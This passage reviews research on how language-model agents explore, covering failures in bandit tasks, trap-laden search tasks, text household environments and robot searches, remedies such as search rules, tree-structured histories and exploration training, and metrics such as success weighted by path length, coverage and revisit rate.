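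Total reward was too noisy to separate good agents from bad ones over 100 rounds. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 even had a higher median reward than UCB. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted *suffix failures*, runs in which the agent never picks the best option again after a given round. In 5 of its 10 runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half, compared with 48% of runs for the greedy rule and 2% for UCB. In most of its other runs, GPT-4 found the best button quickly and stayed with it, so the median reward did not reveal these failures. When the researchers extended the test to 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs got stuck.

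The only configuration that worked combined GPT-4 at temperature zero with the hint to explore, the count and average for each button, and reasoning before each choice. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, it had suffix failures in 3%, compared with 12% when the prompt listed the raw history instead of the counts and averages. The difference is only about four runs, but it fits the gain from written notes in Potapov's mazes.

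GPT-4 got stuck without following the greedy rule exactly. With the plainest prompt, it picked the button with the highest average in only 52% of rounds, while UCB did so in 76%. It tended to press one button for several rounds in a row, and sometimes never came back to the best one. In two configurations where GPT-4 gave probabilities, it failed differently, by pressing all the buttons about equally often throughout.

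Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to diagnose these failures from single choices, which would take fewer resources than complete runs. They gave 30-round histories to GPT-3.5 and recorded what it picked next. The results depended heavily on where the histories came from. UCB picked the least-tried button 46% of the time after random histories, but only 9% of the time after histories that UCB had produced. Two of the four GPT-3.5 configurations looked as reasonable as the successful algorithms, yet both failed in complete runs. A single choice therefore can't show whether a model is too greedy or too random.

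In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tried raising the temperature to make Llama-3.1 8B less repetitive over 500 rounds. Suffix failures occurred in 90% of runs at temperature 0 and 85% at temperature 1, compared with 47% for the greedy rule. At 1.5 they disappeared, but the model exploited the best option less consistently and gave more invalid replies. Temperature changes the choice of each word, and differently worded replies may still name the same action. DORA instead has the model list several candidate actions, then samples among them, widely at first and more selectively later. This removed the suffix failures and resulted in a regret of 28.7, lower than the 34.6 at temperature 1.5 but higher than UCB's 17.6.

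### What Gemma worked out and what it pressed

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes in Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models played 64 bandits with 10 or 20 coloured buttons, for 50 rounds each.

To measure greediness, Schmied and colleagues counted how many different buttons each model tried. With ten buttons and a written chain of thought, the 2B model tried 40% of them and the two larger models tried 65%. Without the reasoning, all three tried only 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried no more than 45%. Coverage stopped growing after about ten rounds because the models kept returning to the best button they had found. The labels also mattered, as the 27B model tried almost 90% of ten options when they had numbers instead of colours.

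*Frequency bias* is the tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the history, even if its reward was low. Schmied and colleagues generated short histories with random choices, then repeated the last action up to 100 times and recorded the model's next choice. They counted a choice as frequency bias only if the history showed a button with a higher reward. The 2B model picked the repeated button in 96% of cases and the 27B model in 14%. The larger model usually made the greedy choice, picking the button with the highest reward. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from pretraining, where a model learns to continue the text in front of it. Later sections describe other tasks in which long histories can cause repetition.

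They also measured the *knowing–doing gap*, a failure to act on knowledge the model has. They had the 27B model write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every button's value and then act on the result. They counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button, which it did 87% of the time. After correct reasoning, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases and the greedy one in 58%. (The paper also gives these figures as 89% for correct reasoning and 64% for greedy choices in other places.)

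Schmied and colleagues define the greedy button as the one with the highest UCB value among those the model has already tried, so it can differ from the right button only if the right button is still untried. In the 58% of cases, then, the model had in effect worked out that it should try a new button, but pressed one it had already tried. Working this out took little arithmetic, since an untried button's UCB value is infinite. A later section covers a different gap, in which agents' moves contradict their beliefs about where they are.

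When the harness made the 27B model press every button once at the start, the model's regret came close to UCB's, so it could evidently use the information from those presses.

Schmied and colleagues then fine-tuned the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. The models played many bandits, and training strengthened the reasoning and actions that led to higher rewards. Regret fell for both sizes. After 30,000 updates, the share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried had risen by 12 percentage points. Its frequency bias after ten or fewer repetitions fell from 70% to 35%, though it remained high after many repetitions. Giving the model an extra reward for each new button during training raised its coverage further, from 50% to 70%. Fine-tuning without written reasoning barely matched the untrained model that wrote its reasoning out. In tic-tac-toe, the same method raised the 2B model's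 average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

They conclude that fine-tuning narrows the knowing–doing gap, but they measured the gap on the 27B model and report fine-tuning results for the two smaller models. Their comparison with UCB is also limited, because committing early can be sensible when few rounds remain. With 20 buttons and 50 rounds, the larger models had lower regret than UCB, which spends its first 20 rounds trying each button once.

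### Tasks with traps

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built three search tasks in which the options that are easy to find early are poor. The agent has a fixed number of queries, and its score is the best value it finds divided by the best possible value.

In *HillSearch*, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10. The curve has seven broad hills that reach at most 5 and one very narrow peak that reaches 20. The simple baseline spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range, then searches around the best point it has found.

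In *MaxSatSearch*, the agent sets 15 variables to true or false and learns only how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition on four variables, and the other 40 give no clue about it. The baseline spends half its queries on random settings and then changes one variable at a time. With 48 queries, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 24 random settings meets the repeated condition.

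*TreeSearch* is closest to a maze. Its root has six branches, three of them traps and three good. A trap gives a reward of 2 at its first node, adds 1 at each of the next six, and then adds 1 only at every fourth node. A good branch gives 1 at its first node and adds 4 at each one after that. The trap is ahead only at the first node and trails 5 to 3 by the second. Following a trap to its end takes about 40 queries and yields 16, while a good branch reaches the maximum of 45 in 12 queries. The baseline picks its next node at random, favoring nodes whose parent gave a high reward.

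The table shows average scores with 48 queries. Where there are two numbers, the first is for one run of 48 queries and the second for the best of four separate runs of 12.

| Agent | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 → 0.30 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.39 → 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 → 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.91 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
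| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 → 0.79 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.66 → 0.71 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.76 |

In single runs, every model scored below the baseline on every task, though Qwen3-4B came close in TreeSearch. JafariRaviz and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-7B's failed runs. In HillSearch, it made about six scattered queries and spent the rest near a low hill. In MaxSatSearch, it changed only a few variables at a time. In TreeSearch, it usually followed any branch it entered to the end, good or bad. The need to walk back to reach another branch can't explain this, because the agent may query any node next to one it has already seen.

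An agent that chose branches at random and followed each to its end would score about 0.74 in TreeSearch. GPT-5 scored 0.63, and may have chosen the trap because of its higher first reward. The researchers ran GPT-5 only with minimal reasoning, so the result may not hold with more reasoning. GPT-5-mini, however, scored lower on all three tasks when its reasoning was raised to medium.

### Why four short runs beat a long one

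JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting a query budget across separate runs can't beat the best single-run strategy, because a single run could make all the same queries. The models don't follow that strategy, though. An agent that commits early gains little from a longer run and more from a fresh start.

They also give a condition for when splitting helps. Let *q*(*x*) be the chance of success with budget *x*. Dividing the budget among *p* separate runs is better if

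1 − (1 − *q*(*x*/*p*))*ᵖ* > *q*(*x*)

Suppose a run's success rate grows with the square root of its budget. If a full run succeeds 20% of the time, a run with half the budget succeeds 14% of the time, and the chance that at least one of two such runs succeeds is 26%. If a full run succeeds 90% of the time, that chance is only 87%. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that when the success rate grows as a power of the budget, with an exponent below 1, splitting the budget helps while success is rare and stops helping above some threshold.

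Much of the gain in TreeSearch can be explained by the number of runs and how many queries each one gets. If four runs each pick a branch at random, at least one picks a good branch 15 times out of 16, and 12 queries are exactly enough to reach the end of that branch. When the total is limited to 36 queries, four runs get only nine each, which limits the score to 0.73. Under that limit, GPT-5 scored 0.65 with four runs but 0.93 with three, which get 12 queries each.

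JafariRaviz and colleagues also tried replacing the history with a summary several times per run, though only with Qwen2.5-7B. With four summaries, the scores rose from 0.33 to 0.52 in HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 in TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 in MaxSatSearch. Besides shortening the prompt, the summaries sorted the results, pointed out unexplored gaps or listed the nodes available next, and in HillSearch they prompted the model to consider whether it was stuck near a low hill. The gains could come from any of these changes. The list of available nodes resembles the list of untried exits that Park and colleagues' harness supplied.

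### Posterior sampling with language models

*Thompson sampling* explores without adding a bonus. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's average reward, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with few trials has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes the highest and the agent tries it again. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* extends this to tasks with many steps. The agent draws one possible version of the whole environment, acts as if it were the true one for an episode, and then updates its beliefs.

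In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) had language models carry out this algorithm explicitly, without prompting any of them to explore. One model reads a written description of the agent's beliefs and proposes a possible environment. Another acts as though the proposal were true. After the episode, a third rewrites the beliefs to fit what happened.

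On a bandit with five options and 100 rounds, this method with GPT-4o had lower regret than conventional Thompson sampling, but only when the proposing model ran at temperature 1.2. At temperatures up to 1, its proposals lacked the variety that the algorithm depends on. They often just favoured the option with the most successes, and the agent became greedy again.

Posterior sampling also explored more effectively than three other agent designs in Wordle and in a combination-lock puzzle with 720 possible codes. In Wordle, even the best of those designs running on the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 did not significantly beat posterior sampling running on GPT-4o.

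A small test called RiverSwim adds movement. The agent starts at the left end of a river, where it can collect a reward of 0.005 at a time, and a reward of 1 lies at the right end. Each attempt to swim right has a 35% chance of success. One of the comparison designs fell back on the small reward in 60% of trials. Posterior sampling did badly with GPT-4o, which struggled to keep the written beliefs up to date. With o1-mini, it matched the conventional algorithm on a river of three positions, but planning problems returned on a longer river.

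### Labels and newer models

By 2026, some models explored simple bandits well when the options had meaningless names. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options and divided their regret by the worst possible regret, so a score of 1 means always picking the worst option. With random strings as names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB, and Qwen3-32B scored about 0.16. These runs had no noise, so trying each option once was enough to find the best.

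When the worst option was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story in the prompt. OLMo-3.1 32B reached 1.00 in a clothing-recommendation task. Gemini was less affected, with regret of 0.17 to 0.27. The models chose by name before they had any results, and a reasonably good first reward gave them little reason to try other options. Negative rewards made them explore considerably more.

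Agents also commit early when the options are other agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents spent 50 rounds choosing which of two peers to delegate work to. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, even though it was the worse one in many runs.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models, including GPT-5.4, on choosing chemistry and biology experiments. The models had to find good candidates among many combinations, using results from earlier rounds. They mentioned exploration in their reasoning 92% of the time, yet mostly picked candidates close to ones they had already tested. The strength of a model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with how new its choices were.

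Akke and colleagues call this a competence gap because the models tried to act on their intention to explore but chose poorly. Gemma, by contrast, had identified the untried button but pressed another. A statistical tool that estimated each candidate's uncertainty helped somewhat, but the models still explored less than the algorithms built into the tool. Exploration recovered when the researchers removed past results from the prompt.

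## Household search: reopening empty containers and leaving others unopened

When searching a house, language-model agents have forgotten where they looked and have stopped before looking everywhere. Without these mistakes, the search should be easier than playing a bandit, where rewards are random and pressing a button once reveals little about it. One look inside a drawer shows whether the keys are there, and the answer stays true until somebody moves them.

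### ALFWorld: a house made of text

Much of the evidence comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that Mohit Shridhar and colleagues released in 2020. The agent reads a description of a room and types commands. One bedroom, for example, contains a bed, a dining table, four drawers, two side tables and a garbage can. In ALFWorld these are all *receptacles*, a term that covers both open surfaces and closed containers.

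When the agent goes to a receptacle, it sees what is on it. If the receptacle is a closed drawer, the agent sees only that it is closed and must open it to see inside. The agent can carry only one object at a time and can pick up objects only from the receptacle where it stands. Other commands heat, cool or clean the object it is holding. An impossible command returns "Nothing happens", without a reason. The six kinds of task are putting one object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, looking at an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it down.

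Suppose the agent in this bedroom has to put a keychain on the bed, and the keychain is on the dining table. The agent opens drawer 1 and finds a pencil. Drawers 2 and 3 are empty. It reasons that people often keep keychains in drawers, and goes back to drawer 1. It keeps reopening the same three drawers until it runs out of steps, and never checks the dining table, the side tables or drawer 4. Each choice looks sensible by itself, because drawers are a good place to look for a keychain.

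That episode is invented, but *Look Before You Leap* includes a real log of an agent that was slow to check the right place. The agent had to cool a mug in the fridge and put it on the coffee machine. The mug was on countertop 1, one of the locations listed in the opening description. The agent opened the fridge, then searched the cabinets one by one, as well as the drawers and the sink, before it found the mug. It then tried to cool the mug while away from the fridge, which had no effect, and the last five of its 100 steps were all this same command. A second agent, which had notes from an earlier exploration of the environment, went straight to countertop 1 and finished in seven steps.

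### What forgetting costs

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of 20 closed containers. A searcher who remembers every container it has opened needs between 1 and 20 openings, with an average of (1 + 20)/2 = 10.5. A searcher without memory picks a container at random each time and has a 1 in 20 chance of success at every opening, so it needs 20 openings on average, with no upper limit. The chance that it still hasn't found the object after 30 openings is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

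A searcher that remembers only the last *m* containers it opened does better than one with no memory and worse than one with full memory. It picks among the other 20 − *m* containers, one of which must hold the object.

| Containers remembered | Average openings | Chance of failure after 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 21% |
| Last 5 | 15.75 | 13% |
| Last 10 | 12.75 | 6% |
| All | 10.5 | 0% |

Remembering half the containers therefore avoids about three quarters of the extra openings that forgetting causes on average. Forgetting adds more openings when the task needs two objects in different containers. A searcher with full memory needs 14 openings on average, and one without memory needs 30, because it in effect starts over when it looks for the second object.

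A different searcher might remember everything but give up after 12 containers. It never reopens an empty container, so better memory can't reduce its 40% failure rate.

### ReAct and Reflexion

In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes short thoughts between its actions. In ALFWorld, these thoughts break the task into steps and list likely locations of the object, giving the agent a rough search plan to refer back to. With the language model PaLM, the best version of ReAct completed 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the best version that produced only actions.

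Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, added a rule that ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. The model then wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and started the same task again with that text in its prompt. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks.

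The repetition rule suits cases like the mug and the fridge, where the same command fails repeatedly. An agent that rotates among three empty drawers never gives the same command twice in a row, so it may continue until it reaches the limit of 30 actions. Reaching and opening a closed container takes two actions, so 30 actions cover at most 15 containers. With 20 containers, even a searcher with perfect memory would run out of actions a quarter of the time before finding the object. The reflection helps because the object is in the same place on the next attempt, so the agent can start with the containers it missed.

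Hu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBrew*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. The model completed 14.8% of tasks with a direct prompt, 31.2% with ReAct and 42.7% with Reflexion. The same model with ReAct scored 54.4% in *Look Before You Leap*, so ALFWorld scores from different studies are hard to compare, even when the model and the style of prompt have the same names.

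### Exploring a house with no task

*Look Before You Leap* measures exploration separately from success, using a list of checkpoints for each environment. The checkpoints cover the places the agent can reach, the important objects and the actions that work on them. *Checkpoint coverage* is the share of the list that the agent discovers. A program checks for discoveries by matching text in the log, and an action counts only if the agent carries it out successfully. An agent that looks into every drawer but never picks anything up therefore misses part of the list.

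The agents explored ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and TextCraft (a crafting game). They could stop before using all 100 of their steps. Qwen3-4B then attempted tasks with each explorer's notes in its prompt. The last column shows the change in its success rate compared with having no notes.

| Explorer | ALFWorld steps | ALFWorld coverage, % | Average coverage, % | Change in task success, points |
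|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 19.3 | 22.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, task-trained | 11.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2 | 35.5 | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, task-trained | 35.5 | 32.8 | 18.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.5 | 36.8 | 30.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.8 | 52.3 | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.9 | 96.8 | 89.5 | +8.6 |

Some models stopped early, and others kept going without finding much. In ScienceWorld, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 4.5 both used nearly all of their 100 steps, but Llama covered 33.7% of the checkpoints and Claude covered 89.3%. The researchers observed that the small open models often got stuck in loops.

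The "task-trained" models were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them only for completing tasks. This training reduced Qwen3-4B's average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. Most of the fall came from ScienceWorld and TextCraft. In ALFWorld, its coverage fell by less than three points, although it took nearly twice as many steps. In one logged run, a task-trained model stopped exploring the bedroom after a single step. In its notes, it listed the furniture named in the opening description and wrote that it needed to explore to learn more.

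These models could still succeed at their tasks despite low coverage. The same kind of training raised Qwen3-4B's ALFWorld success from 30.9% to 84.6%. A model can learn where mugs usually are and how to heat them, and then complete most tasks without examining the whole house. This is a sensible shortcut in a familiar house, but the task-trained model's success fell substantially when the researchers moved objects to unusual places, changed which containers started out closed, or added similar-looking objects.

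### RoboQuest: the cupboard nobody opened

Stronger models still leave places unsearched when they control a robot. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) put five frontier models in control of a simulated arm on a mobile base. At each turn, the model receives images from three cameras and gives one command to move the arm, move the base, wait or stop. It can make up to 200 decisions and must press a physical Submit button to mark the task as finished. The prompt keeps the whole conversation, including the model's earlier reasoning, but only the two most recent sets of images.

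Three of the ten tasks are searches. In Search Room, the robot must collect two or three objects from a kitchen with four to eight compartments. Locked Storage adds compartments that open only when the right token is on a reader. If the robot shuts a token inside the compartment that token opens, it can never get the token back, so this task has dead ends. In Blackout Search, the kitchen is dark and the robot has to carry a lantern in the same gripper it needs for picking things up.

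Each model played 50 versions of every task. "Progress" gives partial credit for opening the right compartment and taking the object out. The last three columns cover all ten tasks.

| Model | Success, all tasks, % | Search Room success / progress, % | Submitted unfinished or wrong, % | Stopped by itself, % | Ran out of decisions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.2 | 0 / 31.0 | 61.8 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
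| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.8 | 0 / 26.7 | 31.6 | 53.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.2 | 0 / 19.4 | 62.8 | 3.4 | 21.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.4 | 0 / 19.2 | 53.6 | 34.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.0 | 2 / 17.5 | 55.6 | 0.8 | 41.6 |

No model completed Blackout Search even once. One missing object fails the whole episode in these tasks, so skipping even a few compartments can greatly lower the chance of success. If three objects are in separate compartments and there are eight compartments in total, a robot that opens six has a 36% chance of finding all three.

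Liu and colleagues traced the failures of the first three models in the table. They replayed each episode in the simulator to determine what each camera image showed, then applied fixed rules to find the first error the agent had not repaired. In 45% to 53% of failures, depending on the model, the agent never put a needed object where it belonged. In more than half of those cases, the object was still in a drawer, cabinet or box the agent had not opened, or under a cover it had not removed. The agent had usually seen that container or cover in five or more observations. Places it had never seen accounted for only 1% to 2% of failures. In about a tenth of failures, the agent had the object in plain view but never acted on it, for instance leaving a dropped object on the counter.

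The categories do not count reopened cupboards. Reopening one wastes decisions, which may indirectly leave other places unopened. But the results show that overlooking possible hiding places was rarely the problem.

Execution errors, such as a missed grasp or a dropped object, caused only 18% to 21% of failures. In Search Room and Locked Storage, when the models tried to open a compartment that held a target, they succeeded 75% to 90% of the time. In four other tasks, success was 8 to 10 points lower in versions where some objects started out of view or under a cover. Failures from missing evidence were more frequent in those versions, while other kinds changed little, which also suggests that the main difficulty is exploration.

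Slow movement is still part of the explanation, especially for Claude Opus 5.5. It needed about 26 decisions for each successful opening, so opening eight compartments would have exceeded its budget, even without counting driving or carrying. When it stopped on its own, it typically had 24 decisions left, about enough for one more compartment. GPT-6 Astra needed about 10 decisions per opening and had more room for a complete search, but in Search Room, most of its failures from missing evidence or wrong decisions came in episodes that ended before the budget ran out.

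Repeated failed actions also occurred in the robot tests. In one task, a chain of sliding bolts locks a box, and each bolt may block another. When the experimenters covered the bolts so that the agent had to find the right order by trial and error, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94% to 37%. Liu and colleagues counted 26 failures by Claude Opus 5.5 in this task, and in 12 of them it had pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan. GPT-6 Astra did equally well with and without the cover.

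### Written search rules

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent how to search. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write short rules from logs of failed and successful attempts. The agent receives up to three rules that seem relevant to its task. The method tests a rule by repeating episodes without it and comparing the results, then keeps, rewrites or deletes the rule.

The first version of one of these rules, "Systematic room search", required the agent to visit everything on a fixed list of furniture, from shelf to TV stand, before going back to places it had checked. By the third round, the rule required the agent to search unvisited receptacles in its current room and return to a checked one only if new information made it relevant. The seventh round dropped an instruction to visit the destination first, which wasted a trip when the object was already nearby.

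With the full collection of rules, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 31.2% to 59.0%, GPT-4o's from 46.4% to 88.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 61.8% to 89.6%. The collection also covers actions such as putting down or heating an object, so the search rule's own contribution is unknown. The agents already had their full history in the prompt, and, as with GPT-4o's labeled junctions in the text mazes, they improved without new facts about the particular room. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded only 47.0% of the time when rules were added but never rewritten or deleted.

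The same advice can also hurt performance. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a library of rules at three levels of detail. The shortest version of the search rule was "Search all surfaces and containers once before revisiting." The medium version added when to apply the rule and an instruction to try unopened places first. The longest had six steps and a worked example. No level was best for all models. The table shows ALFWorld success with the medium library and with one the researchers adapted to each model.

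| Model | No rules, % | Shared rules, % | Adapted rules, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 20.0 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 25.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | 42.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | 41.4 | 65.7 |

Without rules, Qwen3-8B often solved tasks in a few direct actions. Yu and colleagues found that the shared rules interrupted these sequences and made the model explore or deliberate more than it needed to. A thorough search is unnecessary when the object is in the first place the model would have looked.

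To adapt the rules, a stronger model analysed each agent's failures and rewrote the library over many rounds, keeping the versions that scored best in the simulation. The reward also penalised steps that changed nothing, which discourages repeated failed commands. Qwen3-8B then needed 29.2 steps per task on average, down from 39.1. The adaptation took hundreds to thousands of trial runs for each model, which is far more work than writing one sentence of advice.

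### A history that marks dead ends

An agent with a rule against revisiting must still work out what it has visited. Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the Fog*, instead changed the agent's history from a list to a tree. An ordinary history lists actions in order. If the agent tries one route and goes back, the abandoned steps stay in the list, and the model may treat them as part of its current situation. In the tree, each action is a node, and a pointer marks where the agent is now. When the agent backtracks, the pointer moves to an earlier node and the next action starts a new branch. The agent also attaches notes to nodes, such as "no matching item" for a dead end, or a reminder that an earlier product was acceptable but too expensive.

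Their main example was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent looks for a product that meets a description. They did not use ALFWorld. In WebShop, a page with no suitable product is the equivalent of the empty drawer. With the tree and notes, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.577 to 0.706 out of 1 in WebShop and from 0.716 to 0.758 in ScienceWorld.

Among the other WebShop prompts, one that only encouraged exploration scored 0.595. An organised list scored 0.647 without notes and 0.664 with them, and a tree without notes scored 0.672. An organised list was therefore enough for most of the improvement, and the tree and its notes added less.

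Guan and colleagues suggest that agents rarely look further because the human demonstrations they learn from tend to show the direct route to a product and leave out the searching that might have been needed to find it. In the demonstrations used to train WebShop agents, only about 0.1% of actions went back, returned home or turned to the next page. Four agents trained with earlier methods used these actions about 1% of the time or less.

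The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on GPT-4o's tree-guided runs and trained it further by comparing alternative actions. It scored 0.721 on WebShop, slightly above the best earlier method's 0.697. They also report that exploration helped most on hard tasks, where the average score rose from 0.23 to 0.45, and hurt slightly on easy ones, where it fell from 1.00 to 0.89. The difference in overall score is a safer measure, because they defined hard and easy tasks by the earlier method's own scores. An equally good agent with different strengths would also tend to gain on tasks where the earlier method did badly, and could only tie or lose on those where it was perfect.

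### Training for exploration

*Look Before You Leap* takes a more direct approach and rewards coverage itself. The researchers alternated ordinary task training with exploration runs that earned a reward for each new checkpoint, with five task runs for every exploration run. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B completed 90.5% of tasks after this training, compared with 84.6% after task training alone. When it could also explore before seeing the task, it completed 92.7%. Rewarding only exploration gave 49.7%, because the model had too little practice at finishing tasks.

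Training for exploration also changed how agents failed. In failed episodes, the task-trained agent had a repeated-action rate of 63.4% and a loop rate of 16.0%, compared with 24.9% and 7.7% for the agent that had also trained on exploration. The task-trained agent never recovered from an error in these episodes, while the other had a recovery rate of 20.1%. The agents may have failed different tasks, which could account for some of the difference.

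A short exploration phase can be worse than none. When the explorer had only ten steps, its notes made the agent that used them succeed less often. The coverage table shows that notes from the models that explored poorly also made Qwen3-4B slightly worse.

### Lessons from failed searches

Agents might also learn to search from their own failures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested this in ALFWorld and three other environments. They gave each model tasks it had already failed three times. The agents could learn only from further failures, with no outside judgment of what had gone wrong. They could update a written memory, a set of skills or parts of the harness.

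The lessons helped agents complete some of the tasks they came from, but rarely brought lasting gains on new tasks and sometimes made performance worse. Extending the ALFWorld sequence to 800 tasks didn't change this. Reflexion's agent completed 130 out of 134 tasks, but it was retrying the same tasks, so its score doesn't show that lessons help on new ones. A note that the mug is not in drawers 1 to 3 helps an agent retry that task, but doesn't help it search another house.

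Some lessons were also wrong. Zhao and colleagues checked the updates that Qwen3.5-27B made to its written memory in ALFWorld, and found that in 41% of them the model treated something that had contributed to the failure as a success. For example, it praised an exhaustive search that had used up the budget as a good strategy. In about 47% of updates, it misidentified the cause of the failure. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer such mistakes when updating its harness, but still misidentified the cause in 31% of updates.

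When the researchers kept only the lessons they had verified by hand, the agents recovered slightly more of the original tasks. On new tasks, however, they did no better than agents without any lessons in four of five comparisons, because even the correct lessons were too closely tied to particular steps and conditions. Feedback about the outcome and extra time to investigate the failure helped only a little. Successful episodes helped considerably more, perhaps because they show a whole procedure that works. GPT-5.4 also had successful searches to compare with the failed ones when it wrote Hu and colleagues' search rules.

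## A metric for wasted moves

The agents that wrote lessons from their own failed searches often blamed the wrong cause. Researchers reading a log have a similar problem, because a return to a place already visited may be a mistake or a necessary part of the search. The usual scores don't distinguish the two, since they rate a whole run or compare it with a route the agent had no way of knowing. Park and colleagues developed a metric that judges each move separately, given what the agent had seen by then.

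### Success and path length

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of runs in which the agent completes its task. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends two rules for it. The agent must declare that it has finished, so that merely passing the goal doesn't count as success. Researchers should also measure closeness to the goal along the shortest walkable route, not in a straight line. RoboQuest's Submit button follows the first rule. In the corridor map from the first section, the dead end at (3,0) is two columns from the goal but twelve moves away, which shows why the second rule is needed.

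A success rate treats a direct route and a long detour alike. Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of path efficiency called *success weighted by path length*, or SPL:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ), summed over the *N* runs

Here *S*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and *p*ᵢ is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.5. So does an agent that takes the shortest route in half its runs and fails in the other half. GPT-5 was close to the first of these agents on Sandfuchs and colleagues' medium layout.

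SPL is also hard to interpret when the agent doesn't know the map. In the corridor, depth-first search reaches the goal in 15 moves and scores 9/15, or 0.6. If it happens to try "up" first, it scores 1, although it searched no more intelligently. The agent that steps between (2,0) and (3,0) forever and an agent that never leaves the start both score 0.

*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists further faults in SPL. The metric doesn't count turning on the spot, although each turn can require a language-model agent to make one call to the model. The same number of unnecessary moves also lowers the score more on short routes than on long ones. Four unnecessary moves reduce the score to 0.5 if the shortest route is four moves long, but only to 0.9 if it is 36 moves long. Scores from maps with different route lengths are therefore not comparable.

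### Coverage and revisits

Coverage is the share of the environment the agent has seen, and the revisit rate is the share of its moves that end somewhere it has already been. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) measures both in a test where a handwritten digit is hidden behind a mask with a small window. The agent moves the window up, down, left or right, and names the digit when it is ready. In the harder version, two digits stand side by side, and the agent has up to 78 steps to name both in the right order.

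The table shows five of the models on the harder version, with all earlier glimpses in the prompt. Coverage is the share of the digits' strokes that had appeared in the window.

| Model | Moves | Revisit rate, % | Coverage, % | Both digits right, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 5.5 | 17.2 | 20.7 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 13.7 | 6.3 | 53.9 | 22 |
| Claude-5-Fable | 21.3 | 12.6 | 68.7 | 15 |
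| GPT-5.6-Sol, highest reasoning effort | 34.4 | 20.7 | 75.8 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 38.7 | 49.3 | 41.5 | 1 |

GLM-4.6V revisited less than GPT-5.6-Sol, but it guessed after five or six moves, when it had seen only a fifth of the strokes. An agent that stops early has little chance to repeat itself, so a low revisit rate is a good sign only if the agent also saw enough.

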